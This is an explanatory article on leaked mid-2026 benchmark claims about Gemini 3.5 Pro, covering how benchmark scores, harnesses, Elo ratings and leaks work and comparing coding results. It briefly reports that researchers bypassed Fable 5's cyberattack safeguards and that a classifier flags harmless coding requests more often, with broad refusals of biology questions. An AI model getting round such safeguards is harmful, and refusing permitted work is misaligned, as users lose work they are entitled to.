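# The leaked Gemini 3.5 Pro benchmarks of June 2026 and the comparison with rival models

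## The models and how such models are compared

On 11 June 2026, the technology site Geeky Gadgets reported that Google's then-unreleased AI model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in leaked benchmarks. The article's opening lines, which also appear in AInauten's *Leaked Gemini 3.5 Pro Details Reveal Why Google is Falling Behind* (2026), credit the information to the YouTube channel Universe of AI.

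A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The models compared here are large language models, which answer questions, write software and carry out jobs with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Google calls its larger, most capable Gemini models Pro and its faster, cheaper ones Flash.

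### Who could use which model on 11 June

| Model | Developer | Release | Access on 11 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | Developers, as a paid preview |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Developers; ChatGPT users had a faster variant, GPT-5.5 Instant, by default |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Before 28 May 2026 | Anthropic's customers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 19 May 2026 | Anyone, in the Gemini app and Google Search; developers and businesses |
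| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | By 28 May 2026 | Anthropic's customers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Subscribers and developers worldwide, until the following day |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Preview 26 June, general release 9 July 2026 | No public access; OpenAI had not announced it |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google | None yet; Google had promised June 2026 | Google employees |

Google had announced its plan for the Pro model on 19 May at I/O, its annual developer conference. "Give us until next month to get it to you," chief executive Sundar Pichai told the audience, according to the news report *I/O 2026* (2026). He gave no reason for the wait. In *Gemini 3.5*, its announcement of the new series, Google wrote that it already used 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to releasing it the next month. So on 11 June the model was not yet late. Measured results were available for two other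 Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February and Gemini 3.5 Flash from May, but these are not scores for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The two models were close in price. Willison, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, put Flash at $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $9 per million of output, against $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.6 was even less accessible. In June, Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April, still treated its successor as a rumor. OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, a restriction it said the US government had requested (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). General release followed on 9 July, the date of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026); Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) had reported the date a day earlier. The name covers three models of different sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, whose scores can differ widely. On ARC-AGI-3,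 a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI reported 7.78% for Sol and 0.18% for Luna. A claim from early June about "GPT-5.6" that doesn't specify a size could refer to any of the three.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it told customers that its other models would keep running. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s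 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed the return, though the outage had lasted nearly three weeks.

The restored product differed slightly from the launch-week version because Anthropic had added a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Coding scores from 10 June and 10 July may therefore come from the same model with different filters.

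On 11 June, Fable 5 was the only one of the three models that outsiders could test, and it had been out for two days. To run all three under the same conditions, a tester would have needed access to unreleased models at both Google and OpenAI. Without that access, a comparison would have to combine results that different people got in different ways. How much this would distort the ranking depends on how benchmark scores are produced.

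### How a benchmark produces a score

Some benchmarks consist of exam questions with one correct answer. Others set long tasks with many dependent steps, usually involving tools, so an early error can spoil the result. Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on these tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task about 13% of the time. Real models catch some of their own errors, so these figures are too low, but they show how two models can score similarly on short questions and very differently on long tasks.

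A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. A harness can also help one model more than another. When Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building game, and let them keep notes in files, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so the gap between the two models would be smaller in a test without notes.

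Testers also choose a reasoning effort, which sets how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. Fable 5 has five levels, from low to max, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*. GPT-5.6 has six, from none to max, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum. "Max" may not mean the same amount of thinking at both companies. Beyond max, OpenAI offers a setting called ultra, which by default runs four copies of the model in parallel on one job. OpenAI's July announcement credited GPT-5.6 Sol with 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, but the results table on the same page lists that score under ultra and gives 90.4% for Sol without it.

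Time limits have a similar effect. ExploitGym asks agents to turn real software vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. The company's table includes only the six-hour score, next to 15.1% for GPT-5.5, which appears to be a two-hour score. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1.65 times as high as GPT-5.5 in equal time, rather than the 2.2 times a reader would calculate from the table.

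Then there is the number of attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. For ExploitBench, another security test, OpenAI ran every model with five seeds, that is, five different random starting points. A tester who averages the attempts gets a very different number from one who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

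1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts (p = 0.3) has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts (k = 5). Chance also affects scores because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks. If a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a two-point lead on such a benchmark may be luck. This is somewhat less likely if both models faced the same tasks, because the choice of tasks then partly affects both scores in the same way.

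A program can grade a model's answers, for example by running tests on code the model wrote, or a person or another AI model can judge them. Benchmarks also differ in how they score partial success. ExploitBench gives credit for progress toward an exploit, while ExploitGym counts only exploits that work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, more than twice its best result on ExploitGym.

Refusals complicate comparisons with Fable 5, which declines most questions about advanced biology. OpenAI left it out of one genomics comparison for that reason. In ordinary use, Anthropic's service passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Doroshenko (2026), in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, labels its Fable 5 entry "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback", so part of that score may come from the weaker model. Anthropic said such substitutions occur in fewer than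 5% of sessions, but a benchmark full of chemistry or security questions would trigger them far more often. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests with weaker safeguards than most users get.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. A developer-reported score is published by the company behind the model, which chooses the benchmarks and settings. Some of these tests are internal, such as the management consulting tasks in OpenAI's July tables, and nobody else can rerun them. This is a reason to treat developer-reported scores with care, but not much reason to dismiss them. The same tables include a coding benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol trails Fable 5 by more than 15 points, a result that OpenAI had no commercial motive to invent. Outside firms such as Artificial Analysis run their own tests and publish composite indexes, each of which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one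 number. The ranking still depends on the mix of benchmarks in the index. GPT-5.6 Sol stood one point below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, but 2.8 points above it on the firm's index for coding agents.

### Elo ratings

Many jobs, such as designing a web page or writing a business report, have no answer key. Testers then show a judge two models' outputs for the same request and ask which is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website also known as LM Arena, collects such votes from its visitors. From many of these pairwise comparisons a tester can compute an Elo rating for each model, a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

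expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model rated 400 points above its opponent has d = −400, which gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

Doroshenko recorded a more typical gap on the day of the leak report. Fable 5 had taken first place in the coding section of Chatbot Arena with 1,665 points, 98 more than Claude Opus 4.7. With d = −98, the formula gives Fable 5 a win rate of 64%, so it should lose to Opus 4.7 in more than a third of comparisons. Smaller gaps mean very little for any single job. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, OpenAI listed Fable 5 less than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, for a predicted win rate of 52%.

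Elo scores are meaningful only relative to other scores in the same table. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, and a new version of a test can shift the whole scale. Doroshenko listed Fable 5 at 1,932 on GDPval-AA in June, and OpenAI listed it at about 1,760 on version 2 in July, but this drop isn't evidence that the model got worse. A leaked Elo score can't be used to rank a model unless the rest of its table and the version of the test are also known.

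### Three things called a leak

News reports about unreleased models use the word "leak" for material of very unequal value. The most reliable leaks are documents or records from the developer, such as a draft announcement or a line in a software log. GPT-5.6 first surfaced this way. On 1 June, *GPT-5.6 Is Real (a Codex Log Says So)* (tokenmixai, 2026) described an entry in the back-end software of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that briefly contained the new model's name. The entry was decent evidence that OpenAI was preparing a model called GPT-5.6, but it gave no indication of how good the model was. An internal table of results would be much more useful if it were genuine and described the version the company later released.

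A leak can also come from outsiders testing a hidden checkpoint, a saved version of a model during development. They sometimes get to try one, usually because a developer has put it on a comparison site without its real name. *谷歌要放大招* (卜, 2026), an early July article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, described anonymous tests on LM Arena of a model said to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 7 July, 凤凰网科技's *谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro曝200万Tokens上下文，前端部分AI测试赶超Claude Fable 5* (2026) described a screenshot, supposedly from LM Arena, that set the model's drawing of a card reader beside one by Fable 5. Such tests provide some output to examine, but the model's identity is a guess, a handful of prompts is far less than a benchmark, and the developer may keep training the model for weeks afterward.

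The weakest material is an anonymous claim about a model's abilities, with no document or model output to support it. When tokenmixai looked for the origin of the "GPT-5.6 benchmarks revealed" videos and posts, none of them linked to OpenAI and most linked to each other, so ten of them were no stronger evidence than one. Anonymous claims can be nearly right. In June, eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* repeated a rumored date of 25 June for GPT-5.6, and the preview came on the 26th. But many people inside a company know a launch date, and anyone can check it within weeks. A ranking of three models on reasoning, coding and long tasks depends on the choice of harness, effort and grading, and a bare claim includes none of these details.

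## What the 11 June report said and where it came from

The 11 June article, which Julian Horsey wrote for Geeky Gadgets, contains no benchmark scores and names no benchmarks. Horsey compared Gemini 3.5 Pro with its rivals only in words, writing that it "struggles" in certain areas, where Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 have "superior capabilities". The phrase "leaked benchmarks" appears in the page's description, the short summary that a website supplies to search engines, but the word "benchmark" does not appear in the body of the article. Horsey wrote of an "unexpected leak" and of "initial testing", but did not say who had tested the model, which version they had tested or what tasks they had used.

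### The claims

Horsey mainly claimed that Gemini 3.5 Pro was weak in advanced reasoning, coding and long tasks, and that both rivals did better. His only technical example was about coding. Readers could not tell how large the gap was or which rival was ahead. His comparison with GPT-5.6 is harder to believe than the one with Fable 5, because the public could not yet use GPT-5.6.

Horsey reported what he called incremental gains in image understanding, "visual generation" and SVG rendering. SVG is an image format that describes shapes in text, so a language model can draw a picture by writing code. These claims are probably the most believable part of the article, because anyone with a few minutes' access to a model can ask for a drawing and look at it, without a test harness or an answer key. When anonymous samples of the supposed model appeared on LM Arena in July, its drawings were among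 the things that impressed people most, judging by the developers' posts that 卜 collected.

Horsey also reported stricter safety filtering, which he expected to make the model more reliable for sensitive work and less flexible for everything else. He gave no example of a refused request. In its May announcement of the 3.5 series, Google had described safeguards meant to reduce both harmful output and mistaken refusals. Horsey's report of stricter filtering could therefore have come from that public announcement, but the loss of flexibility he expected conflicts with Google's stated aim of reducing mistaken refusals.

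Horsey also expected Gemini 3.5 Pro to cost more than competing models. This was a reasonable guess in June, because Google had just raised its prices with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026) noted. But a trend in Google's own prices is weak evidence of how they compare with other companies' prices, and GPT-5.6, one of the two rivals in the article, had no public price yet.

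Horsey's remaining claim, which did not depend on a leak, was that open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, were doing well at language and multimodal understanding (handling text and images together) for less money. He named none of them. Most such models are more accurately called open-weight, because anyone can download and run the parameters but the developer may keep the training data private. The claim is reasonable as general commentary on the market, but it is not evidence about Gemini 3.5 Pro. It is also in some tension with his list of that model's strengths, which includes multimodal understanding.

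Five days before Horsey's article, Tech Times' *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Nears June Launch With 2 Million Token Context* (2026) had given the model's main attractions as a context window of two million tokens (the amount of text it can take in at once) and a reasoning mode called Deep Think. Horsey mentioned neither, though a person who had really tried the model on reasoning and long tasks would probably have had something to report about both.

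### The video behind the article

Horsey credited one source, the channel Universe of AI, in his opening lines and again at the foot of the page ("Media Credit: Universe of AI"). He did not report running any tests himself or contacting Google. A search of the web and of news coverage found neither the channel's video nor any table of Gemini 3.5 Pro scores from 9 to 12 June, so it remains unknown what, if anything, the channel relied on. It seems unlikely that the video showed a table and Horsey left the numbers out, since a writer with leaked scores for an unreleased Google model would normally print at least one of them.

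AInauten, an aggregator, published a version of the story on the same day. Its only listed source was the Geeky Gadgets article, so it does not independently confirm the story. It added only a comment that the weaknesses were a "platform risk" for companies building on Gemini.

Geeky Gadgets often publishes summaries of YouTube videos. *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro is Reportedly Delayed by Coding Issues* (Horsey, 2026), published on 16 July, summarizes a video by the commentator Wes Roth, and *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delays Explained* (Horsey, 2026), published on 28 July, summarizes one from a channel called AI Master. Such articles can be useful, because some video makers run careful tests of their own. But a summary can be no better than the video, and may be worse if the writer misunderstands it.

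Universe of AI's comparison with Fable 5 cannot have come from an earlier leak about Gemini, because Anthropic released Fable 5 more than three weeks after that leak. On 15 May, the Chinese outlets 36Kr and Xinzhiyuan had reported that a new Gemini checkpoint might have the internal codename Cappuccino. According to *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak* (2026), an English summary from 17 May, their story drew on screenshots from developer communities, anonymous benchmarks and other media reports. It focused on Google's work to strengthen the model's coding, reasoning, image generation and always-on background agents, while the June report focused on how the model trailed its rivals. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still trail its rivals.

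The other leak did include a score. Aigazine described internal documents, shared by a user on X, about a development build called Snow Bunny, which it called Gemini 3.5 Pro. The build supposedly scored about 80% on a reasoning test and wrote 3,000 lines of working code from a single prompt. However, it was compared with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the models in the June article. The 80% figure therefore appears to belong to an earlier episode and can't supply the score missing from the June article.

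The video may still have drawn on a real tester's experience. On 25 June, IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that some users could already try the model through Antigravity, Google's coding platform, and through LM Arena. If the same was true two weeks earlier, a tester could have formed an honest impression of the model's strengths and weaknesses, but only from a few prompts to a checkpoint that Google was still changing in response to feedback.

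### "Bidirectional processing and code infilling"

To illustrate the weakness in coding, Horsey's article cited the model's "limitations in bidirectional processing and code infilling", a claim specific enough to check against what is known about language models. Both terms concern the order in which a model writes.

Most language models write from left to right. The model reads all the tokens so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is then a product in which each factor depends only on what came before:

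P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model can't change a token once it has written it. If line 30 of a program shows that line 3 was a mistake, the model has to write a correction or use a tool to edit the file afterwards.

Google's DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model in the open-weight Gemma family, instead starts with a block of 256 random placeholder tokens and refines the whole block over several passes, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture (*DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* gives a short account). It is "bidirectional", meaning that in each pass it can use the text on both sides of a position to decide what belongs there. An early guess near the top of the block can change once the rest has become clearer.

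The main benefit is speed. A left-to-right model needs 256 passes through its network to write 256 tokens. A diffusion model might, for example, need only 32, although each pass involves more work. In practice, DiffusionGemma is up to four times as fast as comparable left-to-right models and exceeds 1,000 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. Google acknowledges that its quality is lower than that of the standard Gemma 4. The speed advantage also disappears on a busy server, because diffusion uses computing power that a left-to-right model leaves idle when the chip serves one user, and a chip serving many users at once has little to spare.

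Infilling means writing the missing middle of a text whose beginning and end already exist. Suppose a programmer has a function whose first line takes in a list of prices and whose last line returns a variable called "total". The missing lines must use the list and must define "total" before the function returns it. The model therefore needs the probability of the middle given both ends,

P(middle | beginning, end)

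and a model that had seen only the beginning would have to guess what the last line needs. For a diffusion model the task is natural: it can hold the known tokens fixed and refine only the gap.

Left-to-right models can also fill in a gap if the text is reordered. Developers put the beginning and end in the input first, with markers showing where the gap is, and train the model to write the middle last. The model still writes one token at a time, but each token depends on both ends. A capable chat model can often do this without special training if the user pastes in the whole file and asks for the missing lines.

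The lack of bidirectional generation is therefore a poor explanation for why Gemini 3.5 Pro would trail its rivals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 presumably lack it too, like nearly all large language models in commercial use. Infilling also matters less than Horsey implied for the work on which these models compete. A coding agent can read a whole file and send back replacements for certain lines without any special infilling ability. Infilling matters most in autocomplete, where a model suggests code at the cursor while the programmer types and where developers tend to prefer small, fast models.

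The claim more likely comes from a few paragraphs further down the same page, where Horsey lists "inline editing and code infilling" among the features of DiffusionGemma. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, had written about the model's release on 10 June, the day before. He used it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it generated 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or nearly 550 per second. He also mentioned its forerunner, Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that Google had shown briefly in May 2025 and then dropped.

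So the video may well have covered both Google models and explained that DiffusionGemma can do things that are awkward for ordinary models. Horsey, or software that summarized the video for him, may then have turned that contrast into a defect of Gemini 3.5 Pro. This is an inference from the article's text, and only the video could confirm or refute it. Alternatively, someone may have tested Gemini 3.5 Pro on infilling and got poor results, but that comparison would have required an infilling test and the rivals' results on it, and Horsey mentioned neither.

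If the two models were mixed up, the claim about coding loses its only supporting example, though it could still be true. On 16 July, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that coding was one reason for the model's delay. That is better evidence for the claim than the June article, but it doesn't support the infilling story.

### The Gemini 3 Pro model card leak

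Seven months earlier, a leak about another Google model had looked very different. On 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the model card got out ahead of the announcement. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and reports its test results. Fortune (2025) reported that the early-morning leak had developers posting excitedly on X. The file's address was on Google's cloud storage, in a folder whose name began with "deepmind", which gave people a good reason to think it genuine. By the time timkellogg.me's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) posted a transcript, the file had gone from that address. These are some of the scores in the transcript, all for models older than the ones in the June comparison:

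| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions, no tools) | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, no tools) | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 95.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
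| MathArena Apex (harder contest problems) | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, so each model's score on it has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, and chance can't plausibly explain Gemini's 11-point lead over GPT-5.1. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the one-point lead there amounts to less than a third of a problem and is no reason to prefer either model. The card also gave some of the test conditions, such as where the models had worked without tools, and marked the ARC-AGI-2 results as verified by the ARC Prize, the organization behind that test.

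BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* pointed out that Claude and ChatGPT both did slightly better than Gemini on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. A forger who wanted to promote Google's model would have had little reason to include that row. BGR also lists Vending-Bench 2, a long task, among the leaked tests. The card therefore included at least one named test for each of the three areas in which Horsey would later call Gemini 3.5 Pro weak.

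BGR still sensibly warned its readers that the figures were unconfirmed, but the warning soon became unnecessary. Google published Gemini 3 Pro that same day, and anyone could then compare the leaked figures with the official ones. The scores were developer-reported and deserve the usual care, but they could have been proved wrong. It is hard to think of a later result that would have disproved the June article in the same way. If Google had released Gemini 3.5 Pro and reported a lead over Fable 5 on one coding test, a defender of the leak could have replied that it concerned another test or an earlier checkpoint.

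### How later coverage used the report

In early July, 卜 wrote that benchmark data leaked earlier showed clear weaknesses in Gemini 3.5 Pro's reasoning, coding and long tasks, and placed it below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overall. 卜 was almost certainly referring to Horsey's June article, since the piece lists the same weaknesses and rivals in the same order and cites Geeky Gadgets elsewhere. Readers of the Chinese article would reasonably have assumed that scores for all three models had leaked, but Horsey had published no data and no overall ranking.

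The same thing happened to a launch date. In July Geeky Gadgets ran at least two versions of a story that Google would release the model on 17 July. According to 卜, one drew on Universe of AI. AInauten News, in *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Leaks with 2 Million Context Window*, reported that the other credited a channel named World of AI, and added that Google had not confirmed the date. 凤凰网科技 found the same date in an X user's post from 6 July. Enterprise DNA, a business that writes about AI for companies, then reported that Google had confirmed the date.

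Google had not done so, and 17 July passed without a release. Reuters' *Google updates lightweight Gemini models, but flagship still delayed* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company had released three cheaper Gemini models and given no new timing for the Pro version. The date was a claim anyone could check, and it was wrong, but that is only mild evidence against the source, because companies change their plans and Google had already missed its own June target.

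### The July claims about retraining and price

The date came with an explanation. According to 卜's account of the Geeky Gadgets story, Google had abandoned a base inherited from Gemini 2.5 Pro and restarted Gemini 3.5 Pro's pre-training from scratch. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. The timetable is hard to make sense of. Google had said in May that it was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally. If it then started over, it had less than two months to pre-train a frontier model, finish the later stages of training and test the result before 17 July. The timetable might be possible if Google had begun the new version much earlier without saying so. It is also puzzling that Google would still have been using a base from Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it had released both Gemini 3 Pro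 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after that model.

If the story was true anyway, the weaknesses Horsey described in June may have belonged to a model that Google had since discarded, and 卜 should not have used them to describe the new one. 卜 also based the comparison on a leaker's opinion, again without scores, that even on the new base the model could not beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 at the hardest agent work and long tasks.

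The reasons given for the retraining also fit badly with the June article. In July, Universe of AI said Google wanted to fix shortcomings in mathematical reasoning, SVG scenes and image quality. In June, Horsey had reported that the channel found visual generation and SVG rendering to be among the model's strengths. These claims could both be true if the drawings were better than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and still not good enough for Google. But someone who had seen test results could have explained this, and the explanation would have made a more interesting story than either claim alone.

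The reversal on price is plainer. In June, Horsey expected Gemini 3.5 Pro to cost more than its competitors and warned that this could drive away cost-conscious customers. By early July, Geeky Gadgets was reporting that Google meant to offer the model as the better value to attract those customers. Google may have changed its plans within a month, but neither report gave a figure. The blogger at mejba.me (2026) checked Google's page on the model on 4 July and found no confirmed price, model card or published evaluations. AInauten News likewise noted that benchmarks, prices and real user tests were still missing. The simplest explanation for the reversal is that nobody in the chain of reports knew the price at either date.

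In July, 卜 also passed on a leak that Google was using the new base to develop an image generator called Nano Banana Pro. Google had offered a product of that name since the previous year, and its *The latest AI news we announced in December* describes bringing it to more countries through Google's search engine. The leaker may have meant a successor, but 卜 presented it as a new product, which mejba.me corrected.

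Universe of AI and Geeky Gadgets kept covering the model through the summer. On 22 July, five days after the supposed launch, *Google Cuts Gemini 3.6 Flash Tokens for Coding Tasks* (Horsey, 2026) cited the Universe of AI channel on the "continued absence" of Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 27 July, *Google Reportedly Pivots to Gemini 4 Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Flaws* (Horsey, 2026) described the still unreleased model as trailing two new rivals, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weaknesses were now given as "coding efficiency and creative problem-solving".

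On 10 August the site reported that Google had canceled the model. *Google Reportedly Cancels Gemini 3.5 Pro for Gemini 4 Pivot* (Horsey, 2026) hedges in its headline but opens by treating Google's "decision to cancel" as fact. A day later, *Google Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash to Rival Meta AI Models* (Horsey, 2026) said that the newly launched Flash model built on "the earlier Gemini 3.5 Pro", again relying on Universe of AI. The page's description, however, calls Gemini 3.7 Flash only Google's "likely new focus", and its web address contains the word "expected".

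## Coding: what the published results showed

The published coding scores are all for released models. They show how large a gap Gemini 3.5 Pro had to close, but they are not evidence of how well it codes.

Google's best public Pro model trailed Fable 5 by about 26 points on the usual test of work on existing software projects, the widest gap in coding. The gap was less than half as large on command-line tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had already closed part of it.

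### What each test asks a model to do

Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 jobs at a command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Each job has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment with the necessary files), a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The model types commands and reads the output until it treats the job as finished. It has to choose the steps itself, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* stresses that it also has to keep track of files and running programs. The tests then check whether the job is done. Testers normally run every job five times, for a total of 445 trials, and report the average.

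Scores from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 can't be compared directly. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that the new version repaired 28 of the 89 jobs in version 2.0. Some relied on online resources that had since changed, and others allowed too little time or memory for even a correct solution to finish. In the rest, the instructions and the tests didn't match. For example, one job asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, but its tests required a different one. With the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 63% to 70.7% in one harness, although the model had not changed.

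SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real issue, usually a bug report, that a programmer later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. A grading program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees either set and gets credit only if every test passes.

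SWE-Bench Pro works the same way but with harder problems. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, gathered 1,865 problems from 41 projects, many of which require changes across several files and could take a professional hours or days. They kept part of the collection private so that models could not train on the answers. Google and OpenAI report scores on the public part. It has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

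The company Datacurve released a newer rival benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. It has 113 problems in five programming languages, and its prompts are brief, while SWE-Bench Pro's are detailed. The problems come from private code, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* points out.

### The scores

The table has two columns for Terminal-Bench. The first gives scores with Terminus 2, a neutral harness from the benchmark's makers, and the second gives scores with each model developer's own coding tool, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of the figures come from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, Google's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and the results that OpenAI published in July. The Terminus 2 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), an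 outside tester's leaderboard, as it stood in October.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, developer's tool | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | 54.2% | 80.6% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.2% | – | 55.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | 58.6% | – | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | 64.3% | – | – |
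| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | 69.2% | 88.6% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 80% | 95% | 69.7% |
| *Later:* GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8% | 88.8% (OpenAI's figure, harness not given) | 64.6% | – | 72.7% |

Some of these results were published after 11 June. OpenAI released its first GPT-5.6 results with the model's preview on 26 June, and the DeepSWE column is from July. The leaderboard's two entries for Fable 5 are dated 17 June. Until then, the only Terminal-Bench score for Fable 5 was Anthropic's own, 84.3%, from a third harness.

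Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest score in every column except the two for Terminal-Bench, where Opus 4.7 is slightly behind it. On DeepSWE, it solved roughly one problem in eight, while GPT-5.5 solved two in three. DeepSWE has only 113 problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about four points. An error of that size could change the order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of the column, but not Gemini's last place.

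The ranking of the rival models on coding depends on the test. Opus 4.8 scores more than 10 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro but 8 points lower on DeepSWE.

Gemini 3.5 Flash improved unevenly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, beating it by almost 6 points on Terminal-Bench but by less than 1 on SWE-Bench Pro. Google's card also lists the older Gemini 3 Flash at 58.0% and 49.6%, which is 12.3 and 4.6 points below 3.1 Pro. If Gemini 3.5 Pro had led 3.5 Flash by the same margins, it would have passed Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench with some room to spare and trailed it by about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro. This isn't a forecast, since the gap between Pro and Flash models varies, but it does show that Google could have closed its Terminal-Bench deficit with an ordinary improvement and would have needed an unusually large one to do the same on SWE-Bench Pro.

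The SWE-bench Verified column deserves the least weight. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had often failed. The audit found that 59.4% of them (about 82) had serious faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve fairly. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

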